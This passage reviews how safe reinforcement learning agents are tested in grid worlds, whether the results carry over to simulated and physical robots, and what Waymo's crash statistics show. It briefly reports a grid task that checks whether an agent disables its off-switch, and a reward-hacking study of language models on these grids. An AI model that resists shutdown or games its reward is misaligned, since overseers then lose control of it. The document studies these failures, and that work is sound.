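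An agent may collide more often on a changed grid partly because the grid is harder, so the experimenter also needs to compare it with an agent trained on the changed grid. Suppose an agent collides in 2% of episodes on its training grid and 12% after the change, while an agent trained on the changed grid collides in 9%. Then 7 of the 10 extra percentage points come from the grid's difficulty and 3 from its unfamiliarity. If the change adds obstacles or makes them faster, the experimenter should also check that a safe route still exists.

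The researcher has to choose the changes before seeing any results. Suppose a new method is no better than an old one, and chance alone decides, independently for each of the six changes, which method has fewer collisions. The new method will come out ahead at least once with probability 1 − (1/2)⁶, or about 98%, so a researcher who picks the changes afterwards can almost always report a success. Adjusting the agent in response to its test collisions causes a similar problem, because the test layouts then influence the training. Using a separate set of layouts for development avoids this.

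### Lava World and Island Navigation

In Lava World, the safe crossing shifts one cell up or down after training. An agent can survive the shift by checking where the lava is as it moves, or by staying as far from the lava as possible. Leike and colleagues kept other lava positions out of training because an agent trained on many of them would not need to generalise much.

After 1 million training steps, agents trained with Rainbow, an extension of DQN, averaged −72.5 on layouts they had not met, and those trained with A2C averaged −78.5. A successful crossing scores about 40. Some agents walked straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. The agents received the whole grid as input, but they had trained on only one layout, so they had not needed to use the lava's position.

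These averages don't show how often the agents hit the lava. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), a later study of the same grids, includes a failed episode in which the final step into the lava scores −51, evidently −50 for the lava and −1 for the move. If the 2017 agents faced the same penalty, a fall on the fifth step scored −55 and running out of time scored −100. Assuming that no episode succeeded and every fall scored −55, Rainbow's agents fell into the lava in 61% of episodes and A2C's in 48%. A2C's agents may therefore have hit the lava less often, despite their worse average.

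Island Navigation tests safety during learning, when every cell is still new to the agent. The agent must never enter the water, even in its first episode. Rainbow and A2C both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Episodes last at most 100 steps, so a million steps contain at least 10,000 episodes, and 100 falls would occur in at most 1% of them. That rate might satisfy a collision budget, but it breaks this rule. Leike and colleagues supplied the distance to the nearest water, but neither algorithm could use it as a constraint.

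Mani and colleagues made that distance part of the agent's input in their four-layout version, where entering the water also carried a penalty. With the distance, DQN learned to give low values to moves beside the water and high values to moves farther away, and it found the best policy. Without it, DQN gave low values to moves everywhere and stepped back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit. The comparison shows that the extra input helps an agent learn several layouts at once, but because the agent was tested on the same layouts it trained on, we can't tell what it would do on a fifth.

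An agent normally has to learn such a danger signal for itself. Mani and colleagues trained a network to predict how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state, then moved it from one simulated robot task to another. Without further training, the network helped a CPO agent learn the new task faster. A network trained from scratch on the new task led to better final performance, because the hazards in that task were distributed differently, but retraining the transferred network eliminated this difference in performance.

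*Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) trains a network to separate safe from unsafe observations on one version of MiniGrid's LavaCrossing, then reuses it on two harder versions. The network still distinguished safe from unsafe observations well enough to guide exploration, though returns on the harder versions varied widely. Agents using an older transfer method stayed in the safe area around the start and earned no reward.

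### A shield that replans around new obstacles

If the grid changes, a shield with an up-to-date model will still prevent collisions, but the agent may stop in front of a new obstacle and never reach the goal. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* presents a method meant to solve this problem without retraining the agent.

The agent first learns the original grid with Dyna-Q. This algorithm keeps a table of Q-values, one for each action in each cell, and updates it after every move:

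Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next cell, α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. Dyna-Q also remembers where each move led and what it earned, and it uses these memories for extra updates between real moves. In the changed grid, the program then does the following at every step:

1. It checks whether the agent's preferred moves are safe up to a prediction horizon N. In the paper's procedure, N = 0 covers only the next move and N = 1 covers the next two.
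2. If they are safe, the agent makes its preferred move.
3. If not, the program copies the Q-values of every cell within N + 1 steps.
4. It repeatedly picks a remembered cell and action from the nearby area, replaces the action if the shield would block it, and updates the copy with the remembered result.
5. The agent chooses the best action according to the copy, or occasionally a random one. The shield replaces this action too if it is unsafe.

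The update in step 4 uses the result of the replacement action to change the Q-value of the blocked action. Suppose moving right has a Q-value of 40 and the best alternative has 39, but a new obstacle blocks the way and the shield makes the agent stop. Stopping gives a reward of -1 and leaves the agent where it was. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the first update lowers the value of "right" from 40 to 39.86. After eight updates it is below 39, and the agent prefers the alternative.

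The program changes only a copy of the Q-table because a blocked cell may become free again. If it changed the original table, the agent could keep avoiding a gate long after it had opened. But an agent with a short horizon can step away from an obstacle, return to its original Q-values and walk straight back. The agent occasionally acts at random to break such loops.

The researchers trained the agent for up to 2,000 episodes and tested it on two altered grids. In the first, four new obstacles block the route it has learned. In the second, a gate that was open during training stays closed until the third time step. The table shows results averaged over six starting cells in each grid.

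| Method | Path length ÷ optimum, new obstacles | Path length ÷ optimum, gate | Seconds per step, new obstacles | Seconds per step, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q without a shield | Never arrives | Never arrives | – | – |
| Dyna-Q retrained on the altered grid | 1.000 | 1.354 | 0.718 | 0.729 |
| Plain shield that stops the agent | Never arrives | 1.000 | – | 0.747 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | Never arrives | 1.073 | – | 0.862 |
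| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 | 1.150 | 0.936 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 | 1.764 | 0.965 |

The plain shield's two results show how much the choice of test can matter. With this shield, the agent stood in front of the new obstacles forever, but it took the optimal path through the gate because it waited and the gate soon opened. If the gate stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going around would be shorter, but the agent would still wait. The retrained agent took a path 35% longer than necessary in the gate grid, probably because its only input was its position, which doesn't show whether the gate is open.

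Looking one step further ahead was enough to reach the goal in both grids. Increasing N from 1 to 2 shortened the path around the new obstacles by 1.5% but increased the computing time for the whole trip by about 51%. The random actions could explain such a small difference in path length.

The researchers assume a correct safety check for the altered grid, so the path lengths are the informative result. These come from only two grids, which the researchers chose to show what the method can do. Their argument that the method finds the best route also requires a complete model, a horizon that covers every reachable cell and a grid that does not change. They do not claim that it finds the best route when obstacles keep moving. The gate opens once and stays open, which is much easier to plan for.

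### Language models on the same grids

Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on AI Safety Gridworlds without training them on the tasks. At each step, the model received the grid as text, up to four earlier observations with its actions, and the four possible moves. In the prompt, they identified the letter A as the agent and told the model to reason before choosing a move. They did not mention the goal, the rewards or any danger.

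They tested four models from 2025 for 100 episodes each, spread over five random seeds, with a limit of 50 steps instead of the original 100. The numbers of successful crossings in the table are estimates from the averages and standard deviations they report for each seed.

| Model | Island Navigation, average score | Lava World, average score | Lava World, estimated successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
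| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.70 | −34.93 | 21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.98 | −34.12 | 23 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.16 | −54.67 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 45.45 | −6.54 | 51 |

On Island Navigation, the scores vary so little within each seed that no episode could have ended in the water. GPT-5-mini took four steps in 99 of its 100 episodes. In Lava World, the unsuccessful episodes average about −56. The penalty for running out of time is only 50 points, so most of these episodes must have ended in the lava. In one that did, GPT-5-mini miscounted the columns of the text grid, concluded that it had reached the gap, and moved up while it was still under a lava cell.

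These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2017, when an agent that bumped into a wall for the whole episode lost 100 points instead of 50. They also don't measure a loss caused by the shift, because the models had not trained on the crossing in either position.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the grids. They used GRPO, an algorithm that runs a group of episodes from the same start and reinforces the moves from those that score above the group's average. In Lava World, the models' scores rose steadily in both training and validation. The study's description of its training runs doesn't establish whether the validation grids had lava positions that never occurred in training. If they did, the rise in validation scores would be strong evidence of generalisation.

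On Island Navigation, most of the trained models learned to walk into the water. Before training, the four models had average scores between −2 and −8, which suggests that they usually entered the water within a few steps and received no extra penalty. If so, entering the water early scores better than searching for the goal without finding it, as in the earlier calculation for this grid. Çağatan and Zhao think the models mistook the water for the goal, probably because both end the episode. Only one of three runs with the largest model came close to the maximum score.

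### Have the models seen these grids before?

The original grids and their code have been public since 2017, so a language model's training data may include them and their intended solutions. Çağatan and Zhao left the names, goals and hazards out of the prompt to reduce this risk. But the text still shows the grids with their usual symbols, and the models correctly identified L as lava. They may have recognised the task or worked out what the letter meant.

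The Lava World results are evidence against simple recall, since a model recalling a known route would not need to count columns. But GPT-5-mini's near-perfect record in Island Navigation could come from good planning or from memory, because the layout is fixed and the shortest route takes four steps.

An experimenter could separate the two with mirrored grids, which are just as hard to plan in, and with layouts generated after the model's training data was collected. The experimenter could also replace the symbols, but the prompt would then have to explain them, because an unfamiliar letter doesn't indicate danger. Even a new layout changes only the arrangement. The model has already learned from text that lava is dangerous, whereas Rainbow and A2C had to learn this by falling in.

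### Train on many layouts and hold others back

Training on many generated layouts makes it impractical for an agent to memorise them all. How well this prepares the agent for a new layout depends on how much that layout differs from the training ones. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents on fixed MiniGrid mazes after several kinds of training. Agents trained on randomly drawn layouts, a method called domain randomisation, solved a nine-room maze in every test episode. When the maze had fewer doors between its rooms, they solved it in only 58% of episodes. The standard error over five training runs was 17 percentage points, so the runs must have differed widely.

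Those figures measure only success, but Jestel and colleagues also measured collisions, using a simulated wheeled robot that moves continuously and has a laser scanner. They generated four kinds of map: sparse maps with scattered obstacles, mazes, networks of irregular corridors, and maps assembled from tiles to resemble warehouses, caverns and similar places. They trained four agents on one kind each and a fifth on all four, replacing the training maps every million steps. They trained each agent with three random seeds and tested it on 1,000 separate maps of each kind.

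| Trained on | Collisions, sparse maps | Collisions, mazes | Collisions, corridors | Collisions, tile maps | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse maps | 0.5% | 96.7% | 50.3% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Mazes | 9.4% | 2.8% | 5.0% | 17.4% | 66.8% |
| Corridors | 6.4% | 29.0% | 0.7% | 12.6% | 80.5% |
| Tile maps | 1.3% | 18.9% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 86.1% |
| All four | 0.9% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 91.5% |

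The agent trained on sparse maps collided on 0.5% of new sparse maps and 96.7% of mazes. Both figures come from maps it had never seen, so a report of results on "unseen layouts" has to state whether the same generator produced the training and test maps. In the mazes, this agent drove straight towards the goal without avoiding the walls. The agent trained in mazes often overshot the goal on other maps and circled it until time ran out.

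Jestel and colleagues conclude that varied training is essential, and the agent trained on all four kinds of map had the highest average success and the fewest collisions overall. However, on each kind of map it collided slightly more often than the agent trained only on that kind, for example on 4.2% of mazes instead of 2.8%. These differences are small and come from only three training runs, but they suggest that variety may make an agent slightly less safe on familiar maps. Every test map came from a generator used in the agent's training, so the experiment doesn't show how it would handle a fifth kind of map. Training an agent without one of the generators and then testing it on that generator's maps would show how it handles an unfamiliar kind.

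The obstacles on these maps stand still. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers moving traffic in a driving simulator, where an added safety layer cut collisions from 14.76% to 1.88% on the main layout, in which traffic merges. It also reduced collisions on held-out highway, intersection and racetrack layouts. These tests change both the shape of the road and the way vehicles interact, so they can't show which change is harder for the safety layer. In a grid world, an experimenter can keep the layouts the same and test a new movement rule, for instance by training the agent among patrols and random walkers and then testing it against a pursuer.

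## Judge what a result says about robots and vehicles

Even an agent that avoids obstacles on unfamiliar layouts has only been tested in a grid. A warehouse robot has weight, width and imperfect sensors, and people nearby change course when they see it coming. A typical grid includes none of this, and each omission can hide a different failure.

| Left out of the grid | Failure it can hide |
|---|---|
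| Momentum | The robot brakes but slides into the obstacle |
| Body size | The robot clips a corner, or gets stuck in a gap that is one cell wide |
| Continuous time | The robot touches something between two decisions |
| Sensing errors | The robot misses a thin post, or brakes for something that isn't there |
| Delay | The robot reacts to where a person was a moment ago |
| People who react | The robot and a person both step to the same side |

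Experimenters can imitate some of these conditions, crudely, by using slips for motor errors and an observation window for a sensor. People are harder to add, and some grids leave them out even when the task is about them. In one task by Leike and colleagues, the agent crosses a warehouse and may have to be switched off in a narrow corridor so that it doesn't hit any workers. The grid represents the corridor with a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being held until the episode ends, but it contains no workers. The task therefore tests whether the agent disables its off-switch, as intended, but not whether workers would be safe.

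A grid agent normally sees every obstacle inside its window, whereas a robot can miss some, depending on its sensors. The simulated robot in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) had 21 laser beams spread over a full circle, about one every 17 degrees. At a distance of 1.4 metres, neighbouring beams are 42 cm apart, so a table leg can stand between them undetected until the robot moves. *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz, 2025) used 100 beams, which narrows the gap at that distance to 9 cm.

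### Stopping takes space

A grid agent that chooses to wait stops at once. A robot keeps moving during the delay before its brakes respond, and then needs more room to slow down:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 1 m/s², the robot travels 0.3 m before it starts to brake and 1.125 m while braking. It needs 1.425 m to stop, or nearly three cells of 0.5 m.

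If this robot starts to react when a wall is two cells away, it hits the wall at 0.92 m/s. A person who keeps walking towards it, also at 1.5 m/s, covers another 2.55 m in the 1.7 s the robot needs to stop, so the robot has to react when the person is almost eight cells away. An agent with a window of radius 3, as in the task Avoid, would not see the person at that distance.

A delay of 0.2 s is not pessimistic, because the robot that Dawood and colleagues used made five decisions per second. If a hazard appears just after one decision, the robot cannot respond until the next, 0.2 s later, even if sensing and computing take no time.

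An experimenter can add momentum to a grid by making speed part of the state and letting the agent change its speed by at most one cell per step at a time. With speeds of 0 to 3 cells per step in four directions, there are 13 combinations of speed and direction, so a 256-cell grid without moving obstacles has 3,328 states, which is still few enough to analyse exactly. Using larger cells is simpler. If each cell is 1.5 m wide, the robot can stop within one cell, but the grid can no longer represent a doorway or a narrow aisle.

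### Does failure in a grid count against a method?

Leike and colleagues argue that a method that fails in a simple grid is unlikely to be safe elsewhere. This assumes that whatever made the method fail in the grid is also present in the real world, along with further difficulties. The assumption is plausible for Lava World, because an agent that repeats a memorised route after the lava has moved would probably do the same after someone moved a shelf.

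Other failures come from the test. A learning agent may fail in Evade because rewards there are very rare, but an engineer training a real robot could start it closer to the goal or show it successful trips. Agents also fail because training stops too early or because of the grid's rules. In Dynamic-Obstacles, for example, turning on the spot scores better than attempting a crossing.

In four of their tasks, Leike and colleagues also score the agent on something its reward leaves out. They expect ordinary algorithms to fail these tasks because the algorithms are not designed to handle a faulty reward. They justify the tasks by arguing that real designers will also write faulty rewards. Failure on these tasks is evidence about what happens when the reward is wrong, and a robot with a better reward might not have the same problem.

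Invented numbers can show how much such failures matter. Suppose half of all methods would be unsafe on a robot, and 40% of the unsafe methods and 5% of the safe ones fail a grid test. Then 89% of the methods that fail are unsafe, compared with 39% of those that pass. Failing is therefore much stronger evidence than passing, as Leike and colleagues suggest.

Suppose that sparse rewards or short training also cause a quarter of safe methods and a quarter of unsafe ones to fail. The share of unsafe methods among those that fail then drops from 89% to 66%, while the share among those that pass stays at 39%. Before counting a failure against a method, the experimenter should repeat the test with more frequent rewards, longer training or different scoring. If the method still fails, that is much stronger evidence that it is unsafe.

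### Which claims survive outside the grid?

Passing a grid-world test is weak evidence that a method is safe on a robot, because a method that is unsafe on a robot may still do well in a grid, where nothing has momentum and every sensor works. But some conclusions from grid worlds don't depend on how closely the grid resembles a robot.

A proof that a shield prevents collisions under stated assumptions applies to any robot that meets them. The robot in the stopping example doesn't meet the assumption that a robot stops as soon as it chooses to wait. Its engineers would need a new model of how it moves, but the reasoning used to derive a shield from the model would still be valid.

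A bug found in a grid also affects a robot that uses the same code. A collision check that runs only at the end of each step misses an agent and an obstacle swapping cells, and would also miss a robot brushing past a person between two checks.

A method's weaknesses often carry over to robots and vehicles too, if the grid doesn't cause them. For example, the abrupt switch between routes under a fixed collision penalty comes from the trade-off in the reward, so a designer should expect the same problem on a robot.

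An accident rate measured in a grid world can't be used as the accident rate of a real robot or vehicle. If an agent collides in 2% of episodes, that figure depends on the number of obstacles, how they move, how long the trips are and what counts as a collision. All of these are different on a street, and no general formula converts one rate into the other.

Even a relative improvement depends on the mix of hazards. Suppose a method halves collisions with fixed obstacles but doesn't change the number with moving ones. It cuts total collisions by 45% in a grid where fixed obstacles cause 90% of them, but by only 5% on a factory floor where fixed obstacles cause 10%.

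### Simulated robots with continuous movement

Marzari and colleagues tested a simulated robot in a setting more realistic than a grid world. The robot had to reach a random target without a map, using its laser readings and the target's distance and direction. It still chose from six fixed actions, but it moved through continuous space instead of from cell to cell. One training environment had fixed blocks, and the other had cylinders that moved to random positions at constant speed. Collisions did not end the episode.

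They compared four versions of PPO over ten training runs each. The first paid a penalty for each collision. The second paid a penalty for breaking hand-written rules, such as not moving forward when an obstacle is close in front. CROP, their own method, wrote such rules automatically from the collisions that occurred in training. The fourth was PPO-Lagrangian. These are the results in an environment that none of the agents had trained in:

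| Method | Average success score | Average collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Hand-written rules | 8.2 | 84.9 |
| CROP | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4.0 | 2.1 |

The agent with hand-written rules succeeded almost as often as the best agent, but its collision cost was about 47 times as high. It may have spent long periods stuck against an obstacle, and each period would count as many collisions if every contact is counted. CROP's lead over the plain collision penalty is small compared with the variation between runs.

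In discussing training, Marzari and colleagues say that CROP's improvement of 5.87 percentage points over the collision penalty with fixed obstacles corresponds to 11,740 fewer collisions. That figure is 5.87% of 200,000, and their percentages measure how often the network picks an unsafe action in randomly sampled situations, so it is not a count of collisions the robot avoided. They also ran trained agents on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, but they describe that comparison as qualitative and give no count of trials or collisions.

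Dawood and colleagues at the University of Bonn tested a shield based on model predictive control (MPC). At each step, an MPC program uses a model of the robot's own motion to plan a short sequence of moves, then carries out the first move. The usual MPC shield treats a minimum distance from obstacles as a hard limit, but in crowded spaces the program may find no plan that respects the limit. They replaced the limit with a penalty that grows as the robot gets closer to an obstacle, so their shield no longer rules out collisions. They also trained a second agent to adjust the penalty's weights during the trip.

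Each method trained for one million steps in three simulated environments, with three random seeds. The obstacles were pillars and L-shaped walls, which changed position between episodes but did not move during them. Some methods without a shield had up to 200 collisions in training, while the new shield kept the number close to zero. The agent with the hard-limit shield had no collisions, but it reached the fewest goals in the two harder environments.

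Their main score is the number of goals reached divided by the number of collisions. To avoid dividing by zero, they count zero collisions as one, so an agent that reaches 500 goals gets the same score with no collisions as with one. For a robot that works near people, that difference may be the most important result of the test. They also ran the trained agents on a ROSbot XL, another wheeled robot, and plotted how the weights changed along its path. They don't report how many physical trials they ran or how many collisions occurred, so the run shows that the system can work on a robot, but not how reliably.

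### The same methods in simulation and on a physical robot

*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence from hardware. The researchers trained agents to drive a simulated Jackal, a four-wheeled robot, through obstacle courses. They then ran six navigation systems on a physical Jackal, three times in each of three places. One of the six was the dynamic window approach (DWA), a conventional planner that doesn't learn.

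| System | Success on new simulated courses | Successful physical trials, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| DWA | 82% | 8 |
| Plain network trained on 250 courses | 74% | 9 |
| Plain network with a Lagrangian penalty | 74% | 6 |
| MPC with a learned model | 70% | 6 |
| Transformer that sees the last four observations | 68% | 7 |
| Plain network trained on 50 courses | 65% | 2 |

The last system did much worse on the real robot. If each physical trial had a 65% chance of success, two or fewer successes in nine trials would happen only about 1% of the time. The other systems' success rates stayed about the same or improved, so moving from simulation to the real robot did not lower success rates by a fixed amount.

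Xu and colleagues suggest that memory matters more on a physical robot because the real world is less predictable than a simulator. The transformer's seven successes fit that explanation. But the plain network trained on 250 courses succeeded in all nine trials without memory, so more varied training may help just as much. In simulation, going from 5 training courses to 250 raised its success rate on new courses from 43% to 74%.

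Nine trials are too few to rank systems that are close together. Even the system with nine successes could fail in up to 28% of trials, by the bound for records with no failures. The failures also cluster by place. MPC succeeded in all six trials in the first two places and failed all three in the last, a 30-metre course. The researchers also ran only one trained policy for each learning method, so a second training run might have changed the order.

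DWA traded speed for success. It took 35.6 s on average to complete a simulated 10-metre course (0.28 m/s), while the plain network trained on 50 courses took 7.5 s (1.3 m/s). With the delay and braking rate from the stopping example, DWA would need 10 cm to stop and the network about 1.2 m.

DWA also shows how a test setup can make a system look bad. In an earlier version of the paper, its success rate was 43%, about half the later figure. A planner that doesn't learn can't have had a bad training run, so its settings or the simulator probably account for the difference. (The later text still gives DWA an average of 88.6 s before failure, although the trials had a limit of 80 s. The accompanying table gives 62.7 s.)

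All three physical test sites had only static obstacles. In simulation, Xu and colleagues also tested boxes that crossed the area at 1 to 1.5 m/s and pairs of walls that moved in opposite directions, so the robot had to decide whether to pass or wait. Even with the same simulator and robot, the ranking of the networks with four observations changed with the type of obstacle. The transformer did best with static obstacles and with boxes, but worst with moving walls, where it succeeded in 33% of trials. A recurrent network that came last with static obstacles succeeded in 82% of trials with moving walls.

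The designers of the simulated static courses laid them out by filling cells of a 30-by-30 grid, with each cell 15 cm wide. In *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation*, Perille, Truong and colleagues (2020) built five new courses of this kind from cardboard boxes and ran two conventional planners through each course five times. The physical robot took longer on courses with a higher predicted difficulty, almost in proportion. A layout generated on a grid can therefore help predict which courses will slow a robot down. The experiment compared travel times, not collisions, so it doesn't show that difficulty predicts safety equally well.

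Policies trained in simulation can transfer successfully to hardware other than wheeled robots. In *NavBench*, El-Hariry and Richard (2025) report transferring them to a satellite simulator and an unmanned boat, as well as a ground vehicle.

### Safety from a first-person view

A grid usually tells the agent what each visible cell contains, but a robot with a camera has to work this out from pixels. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tests agents on this problem in six tasks built with the engine of Doom, a first-person video game. The agent receives a 160-by-120-pixel image with a 90-degree field of view. Depending on the task, it incurs a cost for standing on lava, picking up poison, falling too far or harming bystanders, so a cost does not always mean a collision.

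The researchers trained six methods entirely in simulation, at three levels of difficulty, for 500 million steps and with five random seeds. They acknowledge that the game lacks realistic physics, so the agents would need substantial adaptation before real-world use.

Fixed penalties cause the same problem here. In the item-collecting task Remedy Rush, the agent that treated costs as negative rewards did almost nothing at the two harder levels, with an average reward of 0.01 and a cost of 0.03 or less. In the hardest version of Detonator's Dilemma, where the agent shoots explosive barrels near bystanders, the same method earned the highest reward but averaged a cost of 19.79, about four times the budget of 5.

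The oscillating multiplier also causes problems in the game. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within budget in only 3 of the 18 combinations of task and level, although it usually exceeded the budget by less than 15%. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the constant adjustment of the multiplier. The PID version, which damps the swings, met the budget in 9 combinations and was never more than 5% over. They describe it as consistently meeting the constraints, which slightly overstates the result because it exceeded the budget in half the combinations.

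The agent also earned more reward when the images were easier to interpret. In one task, colouring each kind of object uniformly raised the reward by 21% at a similar cost. In another, adding the distance to every point in the image raised it by 34%, though for an agent that ignored costs. A grid gives the agent much of this information directly, so grid results don't include errors caused by misreading a scene.

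### Do methods keep their order from grid to robot?

No published study appears to rank the same set of safe reinforcement learning methods on grids and then on continuous tasks or a physical robot. Xu and colleagues come closest, but they start from a continuous simulator rather than a grid. The Lagrangian method appears in enough separate studies for a rough comparison.

| Study | Setting | Result for the Lagrangian agent |
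|---|---|---|
| Jeddi and colleagues | 16-by-16 grid with eight moving obstacles | Never within its budget of 10 |
| Marzari and colleagues | Simulated robot with moving obstacles | Within its limit of 12 in training, but with the fewest successes |
| Xu and colleagues | Simulated and physical robot with static obstacles | More successes than the same network without the penalty |
| Tomilin and colleagues | First-person game | Usually slightly over budget |

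The method missed its limit in the grid but met it on the simulated robot. Although the two studies differed in more than the environment, this seems to count against the argument that failure in a simple grid predicts failure elsewhere. Marzari and colleagues set the limit to the average cost of their penalty-based agents, so they knew it was achievable. Xu and colleagues kept the multiplier fixed during training, which makes their agent closer to one with a tuned penalty.

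A better study would train about five methods on a grid, with at least ten seeds each, and repeat the comparison on a simulated robot with the same layouts, obstacle speeds and collision rule. The researchers could then add momentum, delay and sensor noise one at a time to see which changes the ranking of the methods. A smaller set of physical trials could check the result.

### The exposure behind a real accident rate

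Grid studies cover very little distance compared with driverless vehicles. An agent that completes 5,000 episodes of 100 steps, at 0.5 m per step, travels 250 km, or 155 miles. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, which is 1.7 million times as far. Distance is an imperfect comparison, because a grid agent may meet an obstacle every few steps while a taxi can drive for miles without a close call, but the taxis do encounter real traffic.

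| Source of the figures | Driverless miles | Result compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own data, through June 2026 | 271 million | 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries |
| Study by US car insurers' research institute, July 2026 | 50 million | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer with injuries |
| Earlier peer-reviewed study | 56 million | 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries |

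In the second study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same areas, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The third row comes from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

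Serious accidents are so rare that Waymo's taxis had only a few in 271 million miles. Waymo counts 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than its benchmark predicts. If that is a 95% reduction, the benchmark predicts about 58 such crashes and the taxis had about 3. A new fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below that benchmark. Clubic notes that Waymo still hasn't driven enough to analyse fatal crashes separately.

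Crash counts for vehicles, like those in a grid, depend on how a crash is defined. US federal rules require Waymo to report any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 such crashes in six months, most of them minor. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, about 10.7% of the crashes reported between June 2025 and May 2026 caused an injury. In Phoenix, 40% of collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. A grid test that counts every shared cell equally is more like the federal total than an injury rate.

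The same news report says that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle and fell into the road, where another car hit and killed the rider. A count of shared cells would not capture this death, and in most grids the event would end at the first contact.

The comparison with human drivers also has weaknesses. Waymo builds its benchmark from police reports and adds an estimate for unreported injury crashes. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* says that the comparison excludes motorways, covers areas with practically no snow and can't account for every difference, such as the time of day. Some critics cited by Infobae object that the comparison sets new cars with expensive sensors against an average fleet that includes old ones, so much of the gain may come from automatic emergency braking.

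Averages over several cities can also hide a poor result in one of them. In the IIHS study, the taxis had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but their crash rate in Austin was 4% higher.
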